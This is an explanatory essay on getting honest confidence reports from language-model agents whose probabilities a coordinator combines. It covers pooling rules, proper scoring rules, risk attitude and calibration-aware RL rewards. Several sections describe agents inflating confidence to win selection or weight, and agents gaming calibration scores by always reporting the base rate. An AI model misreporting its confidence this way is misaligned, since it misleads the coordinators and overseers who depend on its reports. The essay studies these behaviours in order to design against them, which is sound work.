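# Getting honest probability reports from AI agents when the reports are combined

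## Beliefs, reports and what counts as an incentive for a trained model

A language model can answer a question and attach a probability to its answer. Developers often run several models on one problem as agents (programs that work with some independence) and use a coordinating program to combine their probabilities into one forecast or decision. Statisticians have long combined human and statistical forecasts this way, and it can work with language models too. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 language-model forecasters of real-world events in 16 comparison groups. In 11 groups, they found two weaker forecasters whose weighted combination did at least as well as the strongest single forecaster.

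Using an agent's stated probability to decide how much that agent counts can create an incentive to misreport. If a higher number brings more influence or reward, an agent may overstate its probability because it reasons about those gains or because its training favored them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from a model misjudging its own accuracy.

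Suppose a software team gives a bug to three coding agents, A, B and C. In the simpler arrangement, each agent reads the same existing patch and states the probability that it is correct. In the other, each agent writes its own patch and states the probability that it is correct. A coordinator combines the probabilities or uses them to choose which agent to trust. A hidden test suite can determine whether a patch works, but the team may run it on every patch, a few, or none.

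### Belief, report and calibration

An agent's belief, which Zhou and colleagues write as $q$, is the probability it assigns to its candidate being correct, given the question and its private information. Its report, $r$, is the number it submits, and the coordinator sees only $r$. Inflation means reporting a confidence above one's belief because the higher number earns a larger payoff. Nobody observes a language model's $q$ directly, so Zhou and colleagues' experiments use the confidence the model gave before any payoff entered the prompt, which they acknowledge is a proxy.

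Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the patches given a 0.7 probability of passing should pass. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean forecast and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size.

An agent can easily be calibrated or honest without being both. Suppose A reads a hundred patches, assigns each a 0.6 probability of passing, and 60 pass. Its beliefs are calibrated, but it reports 0.9 every time because the coordinator favors confident agents. If A instead believed 0.9 and reported 0.9, and the same 60 passed, it would be honest but badly miscalibrated. The coordinator's log would show a hundred reports of 0.9 and 60 passes in both cases, but the remedies differ. Rescaling the reports corrects the honest agent's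 numbers for as long as its habits don't change, whereas the inflating agent has a reason to change its reports once the rescaling begins.

An agent can also get a perfect calibration score while hiding what it knows. Suppose agent A believes that each of fifty patches has a 0.9 chance of passing, and 45 pass, and that each of another fifty has a 0.3 chance, and 15 pass. If it reports 0.6 for all hundred, its measured calibration error is zero because exactly 60 percent pass. Yet every report differs from its belief, and the coordinator can no longer tell which patches are more likely to pass. Honest reports can even score worse, since chance alone can move the pass rate among patches with the same forecast slightly away from that forecast. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), under all the calibration measures in use before it, always reporting the base rate never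 does worse than reporting honestly, and does strictly better for many outcome sequences. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes a related strategy, in which a forecaster lowers its error by fitting new forecasts to past outcomes. Rewarding agents for low calibration error therefore doesn't ensure honest reports. That requires a proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is highest when the report equals the belief.

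### How a coordinator combines the numbers

An aggregation rule turns many reports into one forecast, choice or ranking. Say A reports 0.8 and B reports 0.3 for the same patch. The plain average is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \frac{0.8+0.3}{2} = 0.55.$$

A weighted average, or linear pool, gives agent $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding to one. If the coordinator trusts A three times as much as B,

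$$\hat p = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.675.$$

Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, multiplies the reports after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales:

$$\hat p = \frac{\prod_i r_i^{w_i}}{\prod_i r_i^{w_i} + \prod_i (1-r_i)^{w_i}}.$$

With equal weights this gives about 0.57. Multiplying the odds outright, without the weights, gives 0.63.

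Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work through this same pair of numbers in *Every pooling rule has its world* to determine when each rule is correct. Averaging is right when the two reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies, such as two readings of an ambiguous bug report. Multiplying odds is right when both agents are calibrated, start from even odds, and hold evidence that is independent given the truth. Geometric pooling with equal weights is right when both agents are repeating the same evidence. Three agents that share an underlying model and read the same diff are probably closer to this last case than to independence.

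The rules also differ in how far an exaggerated report moves the combined probability. Suppose A raises its report from 0.8 to 0.99 while B stays at 0.3. The plain average rises from 0.55 to 0.645, but the geometric, or logarithmic, pool rises from 0.57 to 0.87, because the odds behind A's report have gone from 4 to 99. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that logarithmic pooling is also sensitive to probabilities near zero. Tammet and colleagues give a correction for exaggeration. If every agent stretches its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a known factor $k$, a coefficient of $1/k$ on each report undoes the stretching exactly. The correction requires $k$ to stay fixed, but an agent that exaggerates on purpose can stretch its log-odds further.

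When agents offer different patches there is nothing to average, so coordinators vote. Under confidence-weighted voting each candidate answer $y$ collects the reports of the agents that back it, where $y_i$ is the answer of agent $i$:

$$s(y) = \sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y].$$

Suppose B and C propose the same patch and report probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, while A proposes a different patch and reports 0.60. The shared patch wins with a total of 0.85 against 0.60. If A inflates its report to 0.90, A's patch wins.

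Selecting the top $K$ is the crudest rule. The coordinator can review only $K$ patches and takes those with the highest reports. In the general form of Zhou and colleagues, it picks the allocation $a$ that maximizes $\sum_i x_i(a)\,r_i$, where $x_i(a)$ is the value of the slot that agent $i$ receives. If there are two slots and the agents report 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, the third agent gets nothing, but it would get a slot by reporting 0.66. A small overstatement near the cutoff can therefore bring a large gain, and this jump causes most of the difficulty in designing rewards for this setting.

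### Whether working systems use stated confidence

Many multi-agent systems don't collect probabilities from their agents. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most of them settle on an answer by majority vote, by a judge or by consensus. But some weight answers by self-assessed confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that samples several chains of reasoning from one model and weights each chain's vote by the model's own confidence score for it. A temperature setting controls how much the scores matter, and at very high temperature the method becomes an ordinary majority vote. Because all the votes come from one model, this is a team only in a loose sense.

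*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a cruder version, which samples 16 answers per prompt and gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1 for "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain". This weighting beat majority voting on the study's eight classification tasks, and using a numeric score from 0 to 10 did better still.

The setup in *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) is the closest to the bug-fixing team. Eighteen models each write a program and state a confidence from 0 to 100, and executable tests later show which programs work. *MARGIN* keeps running averages of each model's stated confidence and of how often it was right, separately for low, middle and high confidence. It divides the model's success rate by its average stated confidence and multiplies new reports by the result. A, above, was right 60 percent of the time when it stated 0.90,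 so its factor is about 0.67 and its next 0.90 counts as 0.60, before some smoothing for records with few reports. *MARGIN* then weights each model's vote by its corrected confidence.

Correction was needed because raw confidence was misleading on BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks. Models with higher average confidence passed fewer tests (a correlation of −0.69), and when one model was right and another wrong on the same task, the more confident one was right only 42 percent of the time. Correction raised the share of tasks on which the chosen program passed from 13.9 to 27.9 percent on BigCodeBench, and from 87.9 to 92.3 percent on MBPP, an easier set. On HumanEval, also easier, the difference was inconclusive. Some of the gain on BigCodeBench came from breaking ties, since raw confidence left the leading answers tied on 78.5 percent of the tasks. With ties broken at random,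 the gain is 12.75 points rather than 14.

Armstrong's prompts did not reward high numbers, so reports this misleading can evidently arise without a reward. Overconfident reports in a log are therefore weak evidence that an agent inflated them to gain one.

Armstrong leaves strategic behavior out of scope. The models keep no memory between tasks and never see their correction factors. An agent that learned of the scheme could report a confidence of 100 on every patch. Its factor would settle at its average accuracy, so the inflation would soon stop gaining it extra weight, but the coordinator could no longer tell the agent's good patches from its bad ones. MARGIN is also vulnerable to limited feedback. In a test where the coordinator learned the outcome only for the most trusted model on each task, calibration error on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 points.

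Other designers have chosen not to use self-reported confidence. In *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the "confidence-weighted" consensus of the subtitle relies on a committee of language-model graders, which score each agent's past answers and attach an uncertainty to each score. Yao and colleagues chose this because self-reported confidence is often miscalibrated. Their method depends heavily on the length of the record; after one round of grading, the combined answers were worse than those of the average single agent. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a system that resolves conflicts using evidence and earned trust, and describes ignoring self-reported confidence as the system's "most consequential choice".

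That does stop an agent from gaining influence by inflating its report, but it can also lose useful information. If B happened to reproduce the bug this morning, B has evidence about this patch that no track record contains, and the coordinator could learn of it through B's report. Getting that kind of evidence is the reason to elicit probabilities at all.

### Incentive compatibility

A reward rule is incentive compatible when reporting one's belief maximizes one's expected reward. The dominant-strategy form requires this whatever the other agents do. Writing $U_i$ for agent $i$'s reward and $r_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports,

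$$\mathbb{E}[U_i(q_i, r_{-i})] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U_i(r_i, r_{-i})] \quad \text{for every } r_i \text{ and every } r_{-i},$$

with the expectation taken under agent $i$'s own belief. If the team pays A by a proper scoring rule on the hidden test and by nothing else, the rule has this form, because B and C cannot affect A's pay. The main theorem of Zhou and colleagues is also of this kind. It assumes agents that are indifferent to risk and maximize their expected payoff in the current round.

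The equilibrium form is weaker, since it requires honesty to be the best policy only when the other agents are honest too. Suppose no test will ever run, and the team gives A one point whenever its verdict, "works" or "broken", matches B's. Half of all patches work, and each agent independently judges correctly 80 percent of the time. If B is honest and A judges that a patch works, A expects B to agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The honest verdict therefore earns A 0.68 points on average, and the opposite verdict earns 0.32. But if B says "works" about every patch, A does best to say the same and earns the full point each time. Under this rule, it is an equilibrium for both agents to be honest, and also for both to say "works" every time. A designer who relies on the equilibrium form therefore needs some further reason to expect the agents to end up at the honest equilibrium.

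### Training reward, prompted payoff, operator payment

Both forms involve maximizing an expected reward. For a human forecaster, the reward is usually money, which the forecaster wants. For an AI agent, "incentive" can mean at least three things, which *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists together: the training reward that shaped the model's behavior; a prompted payoff, which is a rule in the model's instructions that it can reason about; and operator payment, which is money that goes to whoever runs the model.

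A theorem about rational agents applies directly to someone who knows the payoff rule, wants the payoff, and chooses the report to get it. A profit-seeking operator fits this description best. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 23 models on eight small tasks that economists use to measure human effort, assuming a payout of 25 cents per correct answer. Every model would have earned its operator a profit. An operator who picked the best model for each task would have reached 93.1 percent accuracy, against 82.5 percent for the best single model. An operator paid for selected patches can similarly pick a model that reports high confidence, or prompt the model never to report a probability below 95 percent. A sound payment rule removes the motive to inflate reports in this way, but it elicits the operator's belief, which may differ from the model's.

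A payoff stated in the prompt is a harder case. The model reads the rule and chooses the number, as the theorem assumes, but whether it acts to maximize the payoff is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Belotti and colleagues found that promising money in the prompt had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out which outcomes each of seven models prefers. They then told the model that a winning essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation would bring about an outcome it ranked high or one it ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models had room to do better.

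These null results concern the quality of work, though, and changing a confidence report takes no extra effort. Zhou and colleagues found that stated confidence rises when the prompt ties selection to it. When they also gave models a tool that returned the expected payoff of every permitted report, the models chose a payoff-maximizing report between 78 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the reward rule. Models can probably treat an explicit payoff as part of the task, and often do, without having a preference for it that affects their other behavior. If so, the theorem is an approximation for them, and its accuracy has to be measured for each model and prompt.

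An agent trained with a reward doesn't need to know the reward rule or want anything. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes agents that learn, by reinforcement learning, to state calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 for other agents to use. The reward changes the model's weights during training, and there may be no reward by the time the agent reports on a patch. A theorem can show which reporting habit would receive the most reward on average, but not whether training will produce that habit.

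Even a perfect optimizer might not report its true belief. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the reward model as a contract and the language model as an agent that responds by maximizing the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The best response multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales, where $R$ is the output's expected reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose A's belief is 0.6, and before training it reports 0.9 four times in five and 0.6 otherwise. A quadratic score, which deducts the squared distance between report and outcome, is strictly proper and favors the honest report by 0.09 on average. Yet the fully optimized model reports 0.6 only 38 percent of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 96 percent when $\beta = 0.02$.

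## Choosing a scoring rule when outcomes become known

Suppose the team runs its hidden test suite on every patch and so learns each time whether the patch works. It can then pay an agent according to both the report and the result. Let $y$ be 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails, and let $S(r,y)$ be the payment. An agent with belief $q$ that reports $r$ expects

$$\bar S(r;q)=q\,S(r,1)+(1-q)\,S(r,0).$$

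The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than $r=q$, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the zero-one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It awards one point if the outcome that the agent reported as more likely happens. An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.7 points from every report above one half, so it has no incentive to report 0.7 rather than 0.99.

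### The quadratic score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were "playing the system", choosing the forecast that would score best over the one they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed adding up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes over all categories. The total runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in the wrong category. With only two categories this is twice the squared error, so one can drop the factor of two and turn the penalty into a reward:

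$$S(r,y)=1-(y-r)^2.$$

To prove that this rule is strictly proper, expand the expected penalty:

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2 = q-2qr+r^2 = q(1-q)+(r-q)^2.$$

The agent can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $r=q$. If A believes a patch has a 0.7 chance of passing, it expects a score of $1-0.21=0.79$ from an honest report. Reporting 0.9 lowers the expected score to 0.75, and reporting 1 lowers it to 0.70.

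The squaring is needed to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a linear score instead gives $r$ if the patch passes and $1-r$ if it fails. An agent with a belief of 0.7 then has an expected score of $0.3+0.4r$, which is highest at $r=1$, so it expects 0.70 from claiming certainty but only 0.58 from reporting honestly. Scoring agents by absolute error therefore rewards them for exaggerating their confidence, even if confidence brings them no influence.

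The logarithmic score is $\ln r$ if the patch passes and $\ln(1-r)$ if it fails. A's expected score is $-0.611$ if it reports 0.7 and $-0.765$ if it reports 0.9, so the same lie lowers its expected score by about 0.154.

Under a proper score, the agent described earlier that got a perfect calibration score by reporting 0.6 for every patch also scores lower than it would have by reporting honestly. Its reports average 0.76 under the quadratic score, whereas honest reports of 0.9 and 0.3 would have averaged 0.85. Similarly, in Brier's own example, his ten rain forecasts had a penalty of 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a forecaster who gave the true frequency of rain, 0.3, every time.

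### Proper scores as tangent lines

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy in 1956 characterized all proper scores for finite sets of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterization for general sets. Savage's 1971 paper gave the form used here for yes-or-no events, and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous. Every proper score comes from a convex function, and a picture shows why.

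Suppose we plot an agent's expected payment against its belief $q$, which ranges from 0 to 1. For a fixed report $r$, the expected payment is a straight line from $S(r,0)$ at $q=0$ to $S(r,1)$ at $q=1$. The most an agent with belief $q$ can expect is the height of the highest of these lines at $q$. These maximum heights form a curve $G$, which is convex because it is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines. If the rule is proper, the line for report $r$ meets $G$ at $q=r$, because an agent with that belief does best by reporting it. The line never rises above $G$, so it is tangent to $G$ at that point.

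A designer can run the argument in the other direction. Start with any convex curve $G$, draw the tangent at $r$, and read the two payments off its ends:

$$S(r,1)=G(r)+(1-r)\,G'(r),\qquad S(r,0)=G(r)-r\,G'(r).$$

A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no agent can gain by switching from its own tangent to another. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point and the rule is strictly proper.

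The expected loss from misreporting is the vertical gap, at the true belief, between the curve and the tangent for the report:

$$D(q,r)=G(q)-G(r)-G'(r)(q-r).$$

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the quadratic score, $G(q)=1-q+q^2$, so the curve has height 0.79 at 0.7. The tangent at 0.9 has height 0.91 and slope 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is $0.91-0.8\times0.2=0.75$. The gap is therefore 0.04, as found above. For the logarithmic score, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another.

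### Quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores

A third classical rule, the spherical score, divides the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome by the length of its whole forecast, treated as a vector:

$$S(r,1)=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}},\qquad S(r,0)=\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}}.$$

| | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of payments | 0 to 1 | $-\infty$ to 0 | 0 to 1 |
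| Payment for reporting 0.99 when the patch fails | 0.020 | −4.61 | 0.010 |
| Expected cost of reporting 0.9 with belief 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| Expected cost of reporting 0.999 with belief 0.99 | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 0.00004 |
| Curvature $G''$ at 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Curvature $G''$ at 0.99 | 2 | 101 | 1.0 |

Multiplying a score by a positive constant keeps it proper, so the useful comparisons are within each column. An agent that reports 0.999 when it believes 0.99 understates the failure rate by a factor of ten. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for this is about an eleventh of the penalty for reporting 0.9 when it believes 0.7. Under the quadratic score it is about a five-hundredth, and under the spherical score it is a still smaller fraction.

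The curvature explains these differences, since a small misreport lowers the expected score by about $\tfrac12 G''(q)(r-q)^2$. Suppose the coordinator merges a patch when its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold, which depends on how harmful a bad merge is compared with a missed fix. A proper score is in effect a weighted sum of the payoffs from such decisions, one for each threshold, and the curvature gives the weights. Gneiting and Raftery trace this interpretation to Schervish's work in 1989. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, the logarithmic score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and the spherical score gives more weight to the middle. If the team merges patches without review only above 0.99, it has good reason to use the logarithmic score.

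Under the logarithmic score, a single report of 1 for a patch that fails incurs an infinite penalty. A team can cap reports at, say, 0.99, but an agent that believes 0.999 then cannot report it. The quadratic score has a fixed maximum loss, which makes payments easy to budget. It also penalizes mistaking 0.7 for 0.9 as much as mistaking 0.9 for 0.7, and likewise for every other pair. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that only a penalty proportional to the squared difference, as in the quadratic score, has this symmetry. For yes-or-no reports, the spherical score behaves much like the quadratic one, so most designers can choose between the logarithmic and quadratic scores.

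Agents that worked on different patches are harder to compare, because their expected scores depend partly on how predictable the patches are. An agent whose patches all have an even chance of passing can expect at most 0.75 under the quadratic score, while one whose patches all have a 0.95 chance can expect about 0.95. Meteorologists correct for difficulty with a skill score, which divides an agent's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the reference's score without dividing keeps the score proper, provided the agent's reports don't affect the reference.

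### Forecasts that an agent revises during a task

Fixing a bug can take hundreds of steps, and a coordinator may want a probability at each of them so that it can intervene early. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend proper scoring to this case. At step $t$ the agent reports $r_t$, its probability that the task will eventually succeed given everything so far. When the outcome $y$ arrives, the evaluator scores every report against it and takes a weighted sum:

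$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(r_t,y).$$

The weights are positive and the evaluator fixes them in advance. Raghu and colleagues' default gives more weight to early steps, where a bad forecast can affect more of what follows.

If $S$ is strictly proper, so is the sum. At each step, the agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its current belief. Any other report lowers the expected score for that step without raising it for any other, so the agent does best by reporting honestly throughout. This holds however the reports depend on one another, and even if the probability rises and falls as the agent finds evidence or makes mistakes.

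Reducing the reports to one number and scoring that number can penalize honesty. Suppose B starts at 0.5 and then runs a diagnostic that moves its belief to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. If the evaluator applies the quadratic score to the average report, honest reports average 0.6 or 0.4. Each average is 0.1 away from B's final belief, which lowers B's expected score by 0.01. B can avoid the loss by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7, or 0.1 instead of 0.3, so that the average matches its final belief. Scoring the minimum is worse. B should then open with a report of 1, which keeps its first report from ever being the minimum and gains 0.04 whenever the diagnostic raises its belief to 0.7. Scoring only the last report makes it optimal for B to report honestly at the end, but B can say anything before that without affecting its score.

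Some runs hit a step limit before anyone learns the outcome. The correct treatment scores the reports as a mixture of success and failure, using the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. An evaluator can estimate this probability by restarting the run many times from where it stopped. Raghu and colleagues also offer a shortcut that counts every unfinished run as a failure, but it changes what the agent should report. If B believes that its patch has a 0.7 chance of eventual success, and 0.2 of that would come only after the limit, its best report under the shortcut is 0.5.

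Leaving out unfinished runs can hide a model's failure to recognize difficulty. Raghu and colleagues examined 308 runs by the model Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 145 of them had reached the step limit. These averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the completed runs, and were probably harder. Yet the model's average stated confidence differed by less than 0.01 between the two groups. The treatment of unfinished runs also assumes that the stopping rule gives no further information about success. This is usually true of a fixed step limit, but not of a monitor that halts runs because they seem likely to fail.

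On Tau2-Bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the model's raw confidence reports clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Their logarithmic score was 5.66 points worse than always forecasting the average success rate. Failed tasks with reports even closer to 1 than 0.95 must account for most of this gap, since a report of 0.95 on a failed task is penalized by only 3 points. After Raghu and colleagues rescaled the reports to match observed success rates, the reports scored just 0.008 points better than the constant forecast. Rescaling barely changed a common measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures, so that measure would not have shown how misleading the original reports were.

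### What the guarantee assumes

A strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy under four premises:

- The agent is risk neutral, meaning that it maximizes its expected payment and doesn't mind how much the payment varies.
- Nothing else that the agent cares about depends on its report or on the outcome. Influence over the coordinator's decision is an obvious violation.
- The team observes the outcome, and its choice of which outcomes to check doesn't depend on the reports.
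- The report doesn't change the outcome. If a low report leads another agent to repair the patch, the report affects the result that will later score it.

The third premise can fail even when the team tests every patch. If the tests are flaky or don't cover the bug, the score elicits the probability that the tests pass, which may differ from the probability that the patch is correct. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) works out what payments can elicit when an evaluator sees only imperfect data about what it wants to know. Suppose the team wants A's beliefs about the fraction of user inputs that a patch handles correctly, but tests only one random input. A quadratic score then elicits only the mean of those beliefs. It can't distinguish an agent that is sure the patch handles half of all inputs from one that thinks it handles either all or none, with equal probability,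 because both give the test a 0.5 chance of passing. A second random input separates them, because the first agent gives a 0.25 chance that both tests pass and the second gives 0.5. Two tests are enough to elicit the variance as well as the mean, but the paper shows that no finite number of tests can elicit the median.

### Risk attitude and payment in lottery tickets

Risk neutrality matters because a confident report is a gamble. With a quadratic score, reporting 0.9 earns 0.99 if the patch passes and 0.19 if it fails, while reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that under the usual symmetric scores, risk-averse agents report probabilities closer to one half than they believe, and risk-seeking agents report more extreme ones. If an agent believes the probability is 0.7 and its utility is the square root of its payment, its best report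 is about 0.65. If its utility is the square of its payment, its best report is 1. An operator who profits only from exceptional scores resembles the second agent and may prefer exaggerated reports even under a strictly proper score.

Paying agents more doesn't reliably reduce the distortion in their reports. In Armantier and Treich's theory, larger payments can increase or reduce it, depending on how the agent's aversion to risk changes with the amount at stake. When people forecast dice rolls in their experiment, larger payments increased the distortion.

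A better remedy in theory is to pay in lottery tickets. The score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, so an agent that reports $r$ wins with probability $1-(1-r)^2$ if the patch passes and $1-r^2$ if it fails. Because the only possible payments are the prize and nothing, the agent should want the highest chance of the prize, whatever its attitude to risk. The proof for the quadratic score shows that reporting honestly maximizes that chance. Hossain and Okui (2013) developed this idea into a general method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, and the method became popular among experimental economists.

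Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the method on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the probability that it had chosen red. They only had to report this number, so the experimenters could recognize a false report. All participants read that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw the chances of winning for each report, and 41.5% of its reports were false. In a group that didn't see these chances, 21.7% were false.

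When the true probability was not one half, the rates of false reports were 52.8 and 20.3 percent, and the false reports in the informed group tended toward one half. Another group saw no numbers in advance but learned after each round what chance its reports had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. A more likely explanation is that a moderate lie lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly, while its benefit is easy to see. If the chance of red is 0.8, an honest report wins 84 percent of the time and a report of 0.7 wins 83 percent. The lower report cuts the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red, but raises it from 36 to 51 percent if the urn is blue. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had chosen reports near one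 half to be safe. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the tendency to report closer to one half, but 32.5 percent of reports were still false.

The problem occurs with ordinary quadratic payments as well as lottery tickets. When Danz and colleagues ran the same comparison with quadratic payments, 39.2 percent of reports were false with the numbers and 25.6 percent without. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage truthful reports.

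These results come from people, and a language model may respond differently to a table of payments. Zhou and colleagues' models usually chose a payoff-maximizing report when they had a tool to calculate it. A team can run the urn experiment on its own agents before deciding what to put in the prompt. It would tell an agent the probability that a patch passes, ask the agent to report that probability, and compare the answers with and without the payment table. In the Pittsburgh experiments, a short description of how the lottery worked, without the table, held false reports to 24.5 percent.

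## Training a model on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A designer can use a scoring rule as the reward. Because the rewards come from real test results, the report that gets the highest reward on average is $p$, the actual success rate within each group of cases that the model can tell apart from the others. This doesn't establish whether the trained number also reflects a belief.

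Training is simplest when agent A judges an existing patch, because A then controls only its report. If A also writes the patch, the reward affects both the patch and the report, and a reward that works well for one can make the other worse.

### Rewards that ignore or favor confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Once A has written its patch, it gets the same reward whether it reports a 0.2 or a 0.99 chance of passing, so the training updates don't favor either number on average. Admitting ignorance gets a reward of 0, while submitting a patch with a one-in-ten chance of passing gets 0.1 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is why accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing.

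In practice, a model's stated confidence can end up close to 100 percent. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with the correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked for its confidence only at test time. The model answered 63.0 percent of the test questions correctly. Its calibration error and mean squared error were both 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100 percent every time. On six other datasets, training left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

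Developers also train chat models on human preferences through a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on copies of a response that differed only in the attached confidence score. All the reward models were biased toward the high score, to varying degrees. Language models trained on human preferences were also overconfident in their stated scores on all five datasets.

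Inflating a reported probability doesn't change a reward based only on correctness, but it raises the reward from a reward model like these. Adding a proper score reduces the problem without removing it. If the total reward is the quadratic score plus a bonus of $b\,r$ for reporting probability $r$, the best report is $p+b/2$, where $p$ is the probability of success. With $b=0.2$, an agent whose patches pass 60 percent of the time does best by reporting 0.7.

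### Correct minus squared error

Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting the squared confidence error from the correctness reward. With $y=1$ for a correct answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y-(y-r)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $1-(1-r)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-r^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2 = p^2-(r-p)^2.$$

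The best report is $r=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If A can write one patch with a 0.6 chance of passing or another with a 0.3 chance, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each. The calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the correctness reward, and accuracy was 62.1 percent instead of 63.0. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was again nearly the same. The prompt also made the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Removing the analysis raised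 the HotpotQA error only to 0.09, while adding it to the correctness-trained model lowered that model's error only to 0.34.

The HotpotQA model improved less on the six datasets it wasn't trained on, where its calibration error was 0.21. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question from these datasets, the model's confidences often added up to more than 1, even though at most one answer could be right. A bug-fixing team that trains its agents on one codebase should probably expect similar problems on another.

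More recently, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained several models on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8 percent accuracy with the reward of Damani and colleagues, compared with 56.9 percent with the correctness reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 52.1 percent, compared with 59.5 percent. For Qwen3-8B, the loss was only 0.6 points. Calibration improved for all three models, but calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks were still between 0.20 and 0.28.

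Lee and Lee reduced these errors with an additional penalty. Their model reports a second number, its confidence in its own reasoning. The penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the second confidence when the answer is wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered most of the lost accuracy and cut the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.20 to 0.16. However, the combined reward is no longer proper. With both penalty weights set to 1, the report that maximizes the expected reward is $p/(1+p(1-p))$, which is about 0.58 when $p=0.7$. The penalty may help because it favors understatement in models that tend to overstate their confidence. If so, the model's numbers are useful, but the designer can't use the theorem about honest reports to justify them.

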